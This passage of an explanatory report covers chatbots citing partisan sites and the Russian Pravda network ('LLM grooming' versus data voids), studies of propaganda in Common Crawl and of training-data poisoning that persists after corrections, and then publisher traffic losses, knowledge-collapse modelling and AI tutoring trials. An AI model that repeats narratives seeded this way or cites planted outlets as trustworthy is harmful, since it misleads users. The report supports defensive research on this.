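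NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that the company sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Evidence that chatbots use bad sources helps sell the extension, which is a good reason to want outside checks. NPR's separate test supports the finding for ChatGPT, but not for the other six chatbots. NewsGuard also took part in the propaganda test, whose results were more favorable to chatbots than might suit its commercial interest.

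### The Pravda network

The longest-running dispute about planted sources concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. It writes little of its own and mostly republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. In 2024 it republished about 3.6 million articles. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* summarises a March 2025 NewsGuard report, which found that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time. NewsGuard argued that the network was aimed at AI systems more than at human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

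In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim but flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), four of which used the link to support a falsehood. Almost all the links came from prompts about obscure claims that mainstream outlets had not covered, such as details of supposed biological laboratories. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because of these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, and not because Russia had successfully targeted them.

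The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A data void explains why a chatbot picks up a Pravda page, but not why somebody published it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes nearly everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids without trying to. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's own co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames data voids.

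Neither test reveals much about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as training data. The archive held only 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024, so the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested the following April had probably learned little from the network through Common Crawl. A year later, the archive held about 40,000. That is a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly two billion items a month, but it could be a large share of its material on a subject that few others write about.

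Text in the Common Crawl archive does not always reach a model. DFRLab gave an older Meta model, Llama 3.1, the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. The same method reproduced no text from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab could not test most Pravda articles because they appeared after Llama 3.1's training data ends. A model that can complete a propaganda article won't necessarily present its claims as true when asked about them.

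Once a model has been trained on false text, the effects are hard to remove completely. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and then on truthful corrections. After the corrections, the models answered direct questions correctly, but the false documents still affected decisions that depended on those answers. The researchers also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. These models kept stating that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the inflated number of arrests, so an audit of the number alone would miss the remaining effect.

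### Blocking, ranking and labelling sources

Blocking works best against a network that researchers have already mapped. A search system can exclude Pravda's domains immediately, and a developer can remove their content before training a model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out Pravda and other sites under EU sanctions. But new sites are cheap to set up, and each one has to be identified before it can be added to a blocklist. The *Alaska Independent*, a partisan publication covering the state's Senate race, registered its website on 30 May 2026, about five months before the election.

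A search system can favour sites with a longer record and more links from other sites, without needing a list of offenders. In the data void experiment, the pages that nobody had helped search engines find failed completely, and Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the fake local papers that ChatGPT cited. Google's filtering is not reliable, though, since Gemini cited partisan sites in 41.7% of its answers in NewsGuard's audit. Ranking by reputation also penalises real local papers, which are often small and little known. A study mentioned by Abu-Fadel found that Copilot often passed over regional outlets in Australia.

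Labels keep a page in the answer and give the reader information about it. They would help most with partisan sites, where readers often lack only the owner's name. In Alaska, a group called American Independent Media runs the *Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation runs the *Alaska Navigator*. A reader could easily confuse the *Alaska Independent* with the *Juneau Independent*, an unrelated news outlet that reported who was behind the two sites.

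Every candidate for writing the reliability labels has drawbacks. NewsGuard makes money from its ratings. Governments can sanction propaganda outlets, as the EU has done, but a government with the power to label news could use it against critics. AI companies already rank sources, mostly without publishing how. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) expresses doubt that any chatbot could give political answers that both the American left and right would accept as neutral. A single reliability score probably wouldn't seem neutral to both sides either.

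Statements of fact are easier to defend than scores. Anyone can check who owns a site, when it started and whether all 16 of its stories concern one candidate, and can correct a rater who gets these facts wrong. *MEDIAREF* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a public store of evidence that a language model can use to write background checks on news outlets. It works poorly for outlets that nobody has assessed. For example, the check on one newspaper, *The Jackson Sun*, noted no public record of failed fact-checks, but a new fake paper would have no such record either.

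Labels therefore face data voids too. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should warn users when a query returns little reliable material, and pass the warning on to chatbots. Such a warning doesn't require judging any outlet's politics. The researchers also want more support for journalism and research on neglected subjects, because a planted page has less influence when a reporter has already covered the story.

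## What happens to those who produce knowledge

Reporting costs money, and for about two decades search engines helped fund it indirectly. Websites let them copy and index pages for free and got readers in return. A newspaper could show those readers advertisements or sell them subscriptions. Wikipedia could ask its readers for donations, and a few of them became editors. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, some people who came for an answer later answered other people's questions.

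### How an AI answer breaks the exchange

Suppose a local newspaper sends a reporter to a meeting of the council, which votes to close a swimming pool. Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its search engine, copies the article. When a resident searches to find out whether the pool is closing, Google shows a two-sentence AI answer drawn from the article, with a link. The resident has little reason to click. If they don't, the newspaper has paid the reporter but earns nothing from this reader and has no chance to sell them a subscription.

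Forums lose contributions as well as visits. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, nobody answers the question in public, so the next person with the same problem finds no answer there.

Publishers also complained about earlier services such as Google News, which lists headlines from many outlets. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* that visits to Spanish publishers fell when Google News became unavailable in Spain. Unlike a headline, which can make people want to read the article, an AI answer can replace it. Google says its AI answers also help publishers because the links lead people to useful pages.

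The AI system still depends on the newspaper, because someone has to go to the meeting or read the minutes and then publish the result before the system can report last night's vote. Google could draw on other websites if the newspaper withheld its article, but The Decoder notes that many of those sites, including Reddit and Wikipedia, cite publishers.

### Clicks with and without AI answers

The strongest evidence on clicks comes from a randomized experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The 1,065 participants, all in the United States, used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third, exploratory group used Google's chatbot-style AI Mode.

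Google produced AI Overviews for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when it did not, a fall of 38%. A later version of the analysis puts the fall at 39.8%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches without a summary, which suggests that the summaries caused the difference. People who saw summaries did not search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Across all searches, this is roughly 10 fewer clicks per 100 searches.

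Google has also said that AI Overviews send websites better visitors. In ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they opened or how quickly they left. People who saw the summaries did not rate their searches as easier or the results as better. The experiment did not test whether people found the right answers, so the summaries may have had benefits that participants didn't notice.

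Other figures support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The Taiwanese news site iThome cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% when it did not. They clicked a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time. But Google may show summaries mainly for questions that a short answer can settle, in which case people would have clicked less even without a summary. The research company SparkToro found that 68% of searches ended without a click in 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*. The figure was already 60% in 2024, the year Google launched AI Overviews.

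In Reuters Institute survey data from 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from standalone AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These percentages include everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news, so about 44% of those users always or often click through. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the institute's figure for chatbot users as 42%, and the small difference probably comes from rounding or a different set of countries.

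The 4% shows that chatbots currently send publishers only a small regular audience. The 42% describes the habits of people who already use chatbots. These early users follow the news unusually closely, so the figure could fall as more casual readers join them. People may also overstate how often they click. Chatbot users are more likely than search users to say they click to verify a story or learn about its source, so the link is useful as a check even if it brings in little money.

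### Readers and editors of Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured how Google's AI Overviews affected Wikipedia, a large producer of knowledge. Google added the summaries to ordinary searches in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. About 40% of visitors to English Wikipedia come from the United States, while the German and French editions draw most of theirs from Europe. The researchers therefore compared visits from search engines to about half a million English articles with visits to the German or French versions of the same articles.

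Average monthly visits to the English articles fell by 16% between the months before AI Overviews launched and the rest of 2024. Visits to the German versions fell by 11%, although most of their readers did not have AI Overviews. The researchers attribute only the difference between these declines to the summaries. They estimate it at 5.45%, or 4.82% when they use French articles for the comparison instead. This is about 100 million visits a month. Most of the total decline in English visits had other causes, such as the time of year.

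The estimate covers only the first eight months and includes many readers who never saw a summary. If all the lost visits were American, visits from the United States would have fallen by around 13%. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It blamed AI answers and social media, but a comparison between two years cannot separate their effects.

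Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues of popular, recently created Wikipedia articles. After ChatGPT's launch, articles whose content resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than those that resembled it less. The evidence for a fall in editing was weaker. Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, so a loss of editors might take years to show.

### Did ChatGPT cause Stack Overflow's decline?

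Contributions fell much further on Stack Overflow. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs counted the questions and answers posted each week. The weekly total had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months.

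To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the six months, and the gap reached 25% by the end. For questions alone, the average fall was about 10%, though that estimate is less certain.

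Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, challenge this kind of evidence. They followed 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law and personal finance, and 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants. They compared the first six months after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-detection software found too little AI-written text to hide even the smallest decline earlier researchers had reported for Reddit.

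Ibrahim and Zaki then pretended that ChatGPT had come out on each of 66 earlier dates and repeated the comparison. They found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different types of community had already been growing and shrinking at different rates. Communities for idle curiosity, for example, lost 18% of their posts after ChatGPT's release, but they had been shrinking at that rate before it.

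This is a good reason to distrust studies that only compare a community with its own past. The Stack Overflow result is less vulnerable because it compares different sites over the same months, although a problem that affected only Stack Overflow could still distort it. The decline was also steepest for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, on which ChatGPT had the most training data. A general loss of interest in the site would not obviously produce that pattern. ChatGPT probably caused much of the sudden drop, but Reddit shows that other communities need not decline too. Reddit may even gain from AI answers that link to it often. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which AI Overviews increased comments in Reddit communities by 12%.

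News publishers' losses are harder to attribute. UCLA Anderson Review reports that *Business Insider* lost 55% of its visits from search between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff, but AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those years. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that after May 2024 news sites lost direct visits as well as visits from search, and AI Overviews cannot easily explain the loss of direct visits. Falling interest in news probably explains some of that loss. Tobitt reports that the share of people who are very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% to 46% in five years.

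### Routine questions and original ones

Losing posts on Stack Overflow matters less if they only repeated what the site already had. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to rate the difficulty of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code people posted with their questions also became more complex. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in subjects the site had already covered thoroughly.

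This suggests that people took their routine questions to chatbots, which could often answer them from older posts. Although advanced questions made up a larger share, the site would still have received fewer of them if total questions fell by more than about 72%. Posts of all kinds had already halved between May 2022 and May 2024.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found less evidence that only routine material disappeared. The share of posts that users downvoted barely changed in the first six months, and experienced users and beginners both posted less. Both findings could be right, because votes measure how well users receive a post rather than how difficult it is, and chatbots have improved greatly since then.

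*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) identifies 2,802 people who answered questions on a question-and-answer site both before and after ChatGPT's release, and their average output hardly changed. Another 4,506 people answered only before the release, usually just once or twice, and only 611 started answering after it. Volunteers always come and go, so ChatGPT may not have driven the 4,506 away. The small number of newcomers is more worrying, because the site will eventually need new experts.

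The knowledge may also still exist in less visible places. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis. An AI company can learn from the chats on its own service, but the public and competing companies cannot. Economists have also modelled how private answers could reduce what a whole society learns.

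### Opting out of AI answers

Publishers have long been able to stop Google from using their articles by blocking its crawler, but this also removed them from ordinary search results. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to separate the two choices. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) lets publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI features and AI training, and bars Google from lowering their ordinary search ranking in response. Google must also credit sources clearly and show publishers how people interact with their content in AI answers. The CMA defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rules also protect individual bloggers.

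On 31 August, Google gave publishers worldwide a control for opting out of its AI search features, but few seem eager to use it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, quotes the head of one publishing company as saying in the autumn that "everyone is holding off". Google had told publishers how often their pages appeared in AI answers, but not how many clicks those appearances brought. Its deadline for giving British publishers the click data was 3 December. The control also covers all of Google's AI search features at once, and it may not work for individual pages until March 2027. Southern (2026), in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, reports that sites that opt out may also lose places in Google's lists of top news stories, because some of those lists now appear inside AI Overviews.

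Even perfect data would not solve publishers' main problem, which is that opting out of AI answers does not bring their readers back. If a local newspaper opts out, Google can still answer a question about the swimming pool from a Facebook post and show that answer above the newspaper's link. The newspaper also loses its citation. Publishers would have more power if they all left together, but each has a reason to stay while the others go. A mass departure could also make AI answers worse for the public, because partisan sites could fill in more topics that lack reliable sources.

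The opt-out itself does not provide any payment. The CMA expects it to help publishers negotiate payment from Google, though this is more realistic for a national newspaper than for a blogger. The CMA has said it will consider further measures if publishers do not get a fair exchange.

Agarwal and Sen suggest that Google instead place AI Overviews lower on the results page or make their links more prominent. In their experiment, the Overviews reduced clicks mainly when they appeared at the top. Small sites would benefit from these changes without having to negotiate. Google has recently made the links more prominent, but the experiment tested only removing the Overviews, so it did not measure how many clicks either change would restore.

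### Licences and crawler charges

Some AI companies already pay for content. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the newspaper's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI has also made deals with Reddit and Stack Overflow, and Google has one with Reddit. The forum deals pay the companies that own the sites, although unpaid volunteers wrote nearly all the text. The money may keep the sites running, but it doesn't give anyone a new reason to answer questions.

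Agarwal and Sen expect licensing to favour large publishers, because an AI company has little need to bargain with a small one. They add that payments do not replace the relationship with readers that leads to subscriptions, and that publishers could become dependent on Google's money. Wikipedia's licence, unusually, lets anyone reuse its text for free, so the Wikimedia Foundation instead sells large companies a faster and more convenient way to get it.

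Charging crawlers could spare small sites from negotiating with AI companies. In July 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began testing a system that lets a website set a price for each page an AI crawler requests and block crawlers that don't pay. In principle a local newspaper can use this as easily as a national one, but an AI company can skip a site it doesn't need. A price per page also suits original reporting poorly, because a company can fetch an investigation once and use it in thousands of answers. A site that charged or blocked Google's search crawler would risk its place in ordinary search results. The CMA considered making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, but chose the opt-out control instead.

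### Copyright and public money

Licences are worth more if AI companies would otherwise be breaking the law. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on whether training a model on books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that the training was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had not shown that its model harmed the market for their books, and suggested that better evidence could win other cases. Agarwal and Sen think their results could matter to such arguments because the results show AI answers replacing visits to the sources. They do not claim that this makes the answers illegal.

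Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The money went to authors and publishers, including some little-known authors, whose books were in the pirated libraries and who had registered their copyright in time. Bloggers and forum users got nothing. Copyright is also a poor way to fund news, because it protects the wording of a story but not the facts in it, so an AI system can report in different words that the council voted to close the pool.

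Public funding can pay for reporting regardless of how many people click on it. In Britain, the BBC uses part of its licence fee, which households pay to watch television, to fund about 165 reporters who cover councils and other public bodies. Local news organisations employ the reporters and share their stories with other outlets in the scheme. Most of the jobs went to the three largest newspaper groups, but small outlets that join can publish the stories for free. The scheme was not designed for AI. One weakness is that the government sets the licence fee, so the reporters' funding depends partly on politicians.

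## When good advice reduces what a society learns

Licence fees and public money can pay people whose job is to find things out. But much general knowledge (knowledge useful to many people) comes from people who were only trying to solve their own problems, like the programmers who asked questions on Stack Overflow. A doctor may read up on an unusual disease to treat one patient and later write a case report for colleagues. If an AI system had solved the problem first, the doctor might not have written the report.

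*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI advice can be accurate and help everyone who uses it, yet leave later generations worse off. In the worst case, called knowledge collapse, a community's general knowledge dwindles to nothing. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can establish the conditions for a collapse but not how likely one is.

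### How the model works

Each person in the model makes decisions that depend on two unknown facts. One is the same for everyone, such as how a disease responds to a drug, and the other is specific to that person, such as their symptoms. Each person guesses both, and a guess counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the remaining error. Three quantities matter most:

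- X is the precision of the community's general knowledge.
- e is the effort each person puts into learning.
- τ (tau) is the precision of the AI's advice about a person's own situation, or AI accuracy for short.

Effort teaches people about their own situation and also adds a little to general knowledge. Nobody takes the second benefit into account when deciding how hard to work, because one person's contribution is too small to change X. A person's precision about their own situation, Y, is:

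Y = prior precision + λ_I·e + τ

The prior precision is how much the person knows at the start, and λ_I is how much they learn about their own situation per unit of effort. Effort and AI advice add together, so one can replace the other.

A guess with precision p is right with probability G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If a decision pays off only when both guesses are right, the net payoff is G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α. The last term is the cost of effort, and α sets how quickly that cost rises. People choose the effort at which a little more would cost exactly what it gains:

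λ_I·G(X)·g(Y) = e^(α−1)

Here g is the slope of G, and G gets flatter as Y rises. Better AI advice therefore makes effort less rewarding. Effort becomes more rewarding, however, when general knowledge improves, because knowing your symptoms is more useful when medicine understands the disease.

General knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

X′ = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + λ_G·I·e))

X′ is next period's X, I is the size of the community that shares what it learns, and λ_G is how much each unit of effort contributes. The formula first adds everyone's contributions to X. It then adds uncertainty, Σ², because the world changes, for example when new diseases appear or banks invent new products. If nobody makes an effort, general knowledge goes out of date.

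Accurate advice lowers effort, which lowers next period's X. A lower X makes effort less rewarding, so the next generation tries even less.

### When the decline becomes a trap

Whether this loop ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it becomes less rewarding. In the model, a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 1/(α − 1) percent. Total collapse is a stable outcome if this figure is above 4 (α − 1 is below 1/4). At 4, a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third.

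The number 1/4 comes from comparing two rates when X is close to zero. The effort needed to keep X steady is proportional to X². The effort people choose is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)), which is 2.5 when α is 1.2. If X then halves, the effort needed falls to 25% of what it was, but the effort chosen falls to 18%. That is too little to keep X steady, so X falls again.

When α − 1 is below 1/4 and AI is not too accurate, a community can end up with either plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on whether it starts with more than a threshold amount. More accurate AI raises this threshold. Past a critical accuracy, every community ends up with no general knowledge.

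When α − 1 is above 1/4, there is no tipping point, and any community that starts with some general knowledge keeps some. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even here, beyond some level of accuracy, more accurate AI reduces the long-run payoff, which tends to zero as accuracy grows without limit. Kallel and El Louadi, who wrote a long critique of the model, are therefore too generous in describing this case as "benign coexistence".

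When α − 1 is below 1/4, the long-run payoff likewise rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, calls the turning point the "sweet spot".

### A worked example

We chose the parameters in our illustration below so that collapse is possible. They do not come from the paper or from data. Let α = 1.2, prior precision = 0.25, λ_I = 1, λ_G·I = 200 and Σ² = 0.25, and suppose a decision succeeds only when both guesses are right.

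Without AI, X settles near 3.16 and the net payoff near 0.36. Once people have an AI system with τ = 1, they guess their own situation correctly 74% of the time instead of 42%, and the payoff rises to 0.68. They also cut their effort by more than 99%.

| Periods since AI arrived | X | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.16 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 3.16 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.54 |
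| 3 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

In the ninth period after AI arrives, the payoff drops below its old level, and it keeps falling towards zero. The AI's advice about each person's situation is still as accurate as it was on the first day, but people no longer know enough about the general question to benefit from it.

The decline is fast because knowledge in this example goes out of date quickly. With Σ² at 0.25, even perfect general knowledge today would have a precision of only 4 next period. Modeling a subject that changes slowly, such as anatomy, would require a much smaller Σ². The model does not specify how many years a period lasts.

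Less accurate AI does better in the long run. With τ = 0.2, X settles near 1.9 and the payoff near 0.42, which is higher than without AI. (The paper's proof of a single best accuracy requires a prior precision of at least 0.41, so it does not formally cover this example, but the payoff still rises and then falls.)

### How much depends on the assumptions

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that advice about your own situation is worthless without general knowledge. A doctor who sees the symptoms but misunderstands the disease cannot treat it. But a patient can take the right pill without knowing how it works, and the researchers themselves imagine AI systems that trade on an investor's behalf. If correct advice had any value by itself, people would still make some effort when general knowledge was zero. That effort would add to general knowledge, which therefore could not stay at zero, though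 it might settle at a low level.

The assumption that AI creates no general knowledge is harder to defend. AI systems have made new discoveries in mathematics, and Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are available to every biologist. They add that AI could help people share more of what they learn, such as by helping a doctor publish a report on a difficult case.

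One of the paper's extensions lets AI add a fixed amount of precision to general knowledge each period. X then never reaches zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it. In the worked example, human effort added about 12 units of precision per period before AI. If the AI system with τ = 1 added just 0.05 units per period, the long-run payoff would stay at its old level of 0.36. If it added 1 unit, the payoff would be about 0.58. The amount needed to maintain the old payoff is small because the first units of precision help the most, but it would be harder to achieve in subjects where nobody can quickly check whether an AI's discovery is right.

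AI could also help by pooling what people already know. Another extension lets the community's effective size, I, grow with AI accuracy, τ. With α at 1.2, each extra unit of τ would have to multiply I by at least 12 to stop X from eventually vanishing. Better pooling alone is therefore a much weaker defence than new discoveries.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it learns for one period, for their own benefit, and then leaves. Real societies include older experts who teach apprentices, write textbooks and correct mistakes, and who find their reward in helping others. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose role in many evolutionary accounts explains why humans live so long past childbearing age. A few such experts would keep X above zero in the same way that discoveries by AI would.

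This is a good objection to the idea of a total collapse, but it's less reassuring about a large decline. After ChatGPT's release, experienced users as well as beginners posted less on Stack Overflow. Today's experts also learned their subjects by working through problems as beginners. If young people stop doing that, fewer experts will replace the current ones when they retire.

People might also cut their private effort more than their public contributions. A programmer who uses AI for routine bugs may still write up the unusual ones. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this by making contributions proportional to e^β, where a smaller β means contributions fall less when effort falls. The condition for a stable collapse then becomes α − 1 < β/4. In the worked example, the trap would disappear if β were below 0.8.

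Falling payoffs could also push people to start learning again. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation in which people who copy a wrong answer from AI can go back and learn for themselves, which leaves the population better off. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, bad outcomes instead discourage learning, because a lower X makes effort less worthwhile.

Kallel and El Louadi consider α, which describes how effort responds to its reward, the most important unknown, and nobody has measured it. Doctors and lawyers have to keep learning because of licensing rules, legal liability and their reputations, so their effort probably falls less than that of someone choosing a pension. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that receive AI tools at different times, which would measure how public contributions respond to AI, though not α itself. They also note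 that people have predicted mental decline before, as when Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, but they accept that AI differs because it can replace reasoning as well as remembering.

### Does AI replace learning?

The most extensive evidence that students study less comes from ALEKS, an online maths platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million learning sessions from 2015 to 2025. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and adjust a graph on screen. After ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

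On supervised placement tests, where students could not use AI, their speed on word problems did not change, which suggests they had not simply become quicker at them. Their odds of answering a word problem correctly on these tests fell by 25% relative to graph problems, enough to lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. This estimate rests on only 6,698 answers, and the plausible range runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, as you would expect if students were using AI to answer.

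These changes are large, but much smaller than the 99% drop in effort in the worked example. The comparison is loose, because the 26.9% is an average that includes students who never used AI, and time spent is only a rough measure of effort. Unlike the people in the model, students have exams to pass, which gives them an extra reason to learn.

Experiments have found that practising with AI can hurt later work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used it did worse on three further problems and were more likely to give up. Some of that could be due to the surprise of losing the assistant.

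A longer test in a university course on mathematical proofs found less harm. According to *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who received an AI system early scored 2.56 points higher on homework. They did not do better on a midterm exam without AI, where they scored about 2.5 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, though a gap of that size could easily be chance.

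### AI tutors in classrooms

A tutor should encourage effort rather than replace it, and three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results.

The most positive result came from Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half the classrooms used Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs on a shared device. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Of Gemini's messages, 76.4% included guiding questions and only 2.1% gave direct solutions. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the exams. Students who were already good at maths gained the most.

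*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The students used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial maths sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain that earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, so the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if students used it more.

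The third trial, at the University of Maryland, found that access to an AI assistant lowered students' grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 instructors the assistant for their courses, which had 2,379 students in total. Where instructors taught sections of the same course, students with access received final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support.

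*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that the assistant caused the drop in grades. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it just once. If the assistant affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by nearly two standard deviations to lower the average for all students with access by 0.29 standard deviations. Differences between a small number of instructors are a more likely explanation. The trial was also a weak test of tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers instead of giving them.

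| Trial | How students used AI | Change in scores or grades, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone (Google and Fab AI) | In pairs, in lessons planned by teachers | +0.26 |
| Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | Available during practice, seldom used | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Maryland (Liu and colleagues) | Optional, about 15% ever used it | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

Other experiments suggest that how teachers use AI matters a great deal. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Students learned 0.32 standard deviations more, measured mostly by supervised pen-and-paper exams. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave an AI tutor to some of 334 university students preparing for an exam. Those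 who had the tutor learned more and did not cut back on reading, contrary to the model's assumption.

Teachers can't yet assume that these results will hold in their own schools. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counted 52 causal studies in November, up from 20 in March, and warned against generalising from them to American schools. None of the trials described here measured whether students went on to contribute to general knowledge, which is the part of learning the model is about.

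### Limiting the accuracy of advice

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could protect learning by adding random noise to AI advice. In their best policy, the regulator first suppresses personalised advice completely, so that people return to learning and general knowledge recovers. It then allows advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the optimal level. The regulator can skip the first step if a community still has enough general knowledge, and no cap is needed if AI is less accurate than the optimal level.

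If a regulator in the worked example banned the AI in the ninth period, the payoff would fall from 0.35 to 0.18 and take three more periods to return to 0.36. The calculation behind the policy counts only the average payoff over an unlimited future, so it gives no weight to these losses or to the gains of the nine generations that were better off with accurate AI.

A cap would also be hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that a single country's cap would put its companies at a disadvantage. Accuracy is also difficult to define in law, since a chatbot can be good at tax questions and bad at medical ones. Kallel and El Louadi see more hope in rules for particular professions or warnings like those on medicines.

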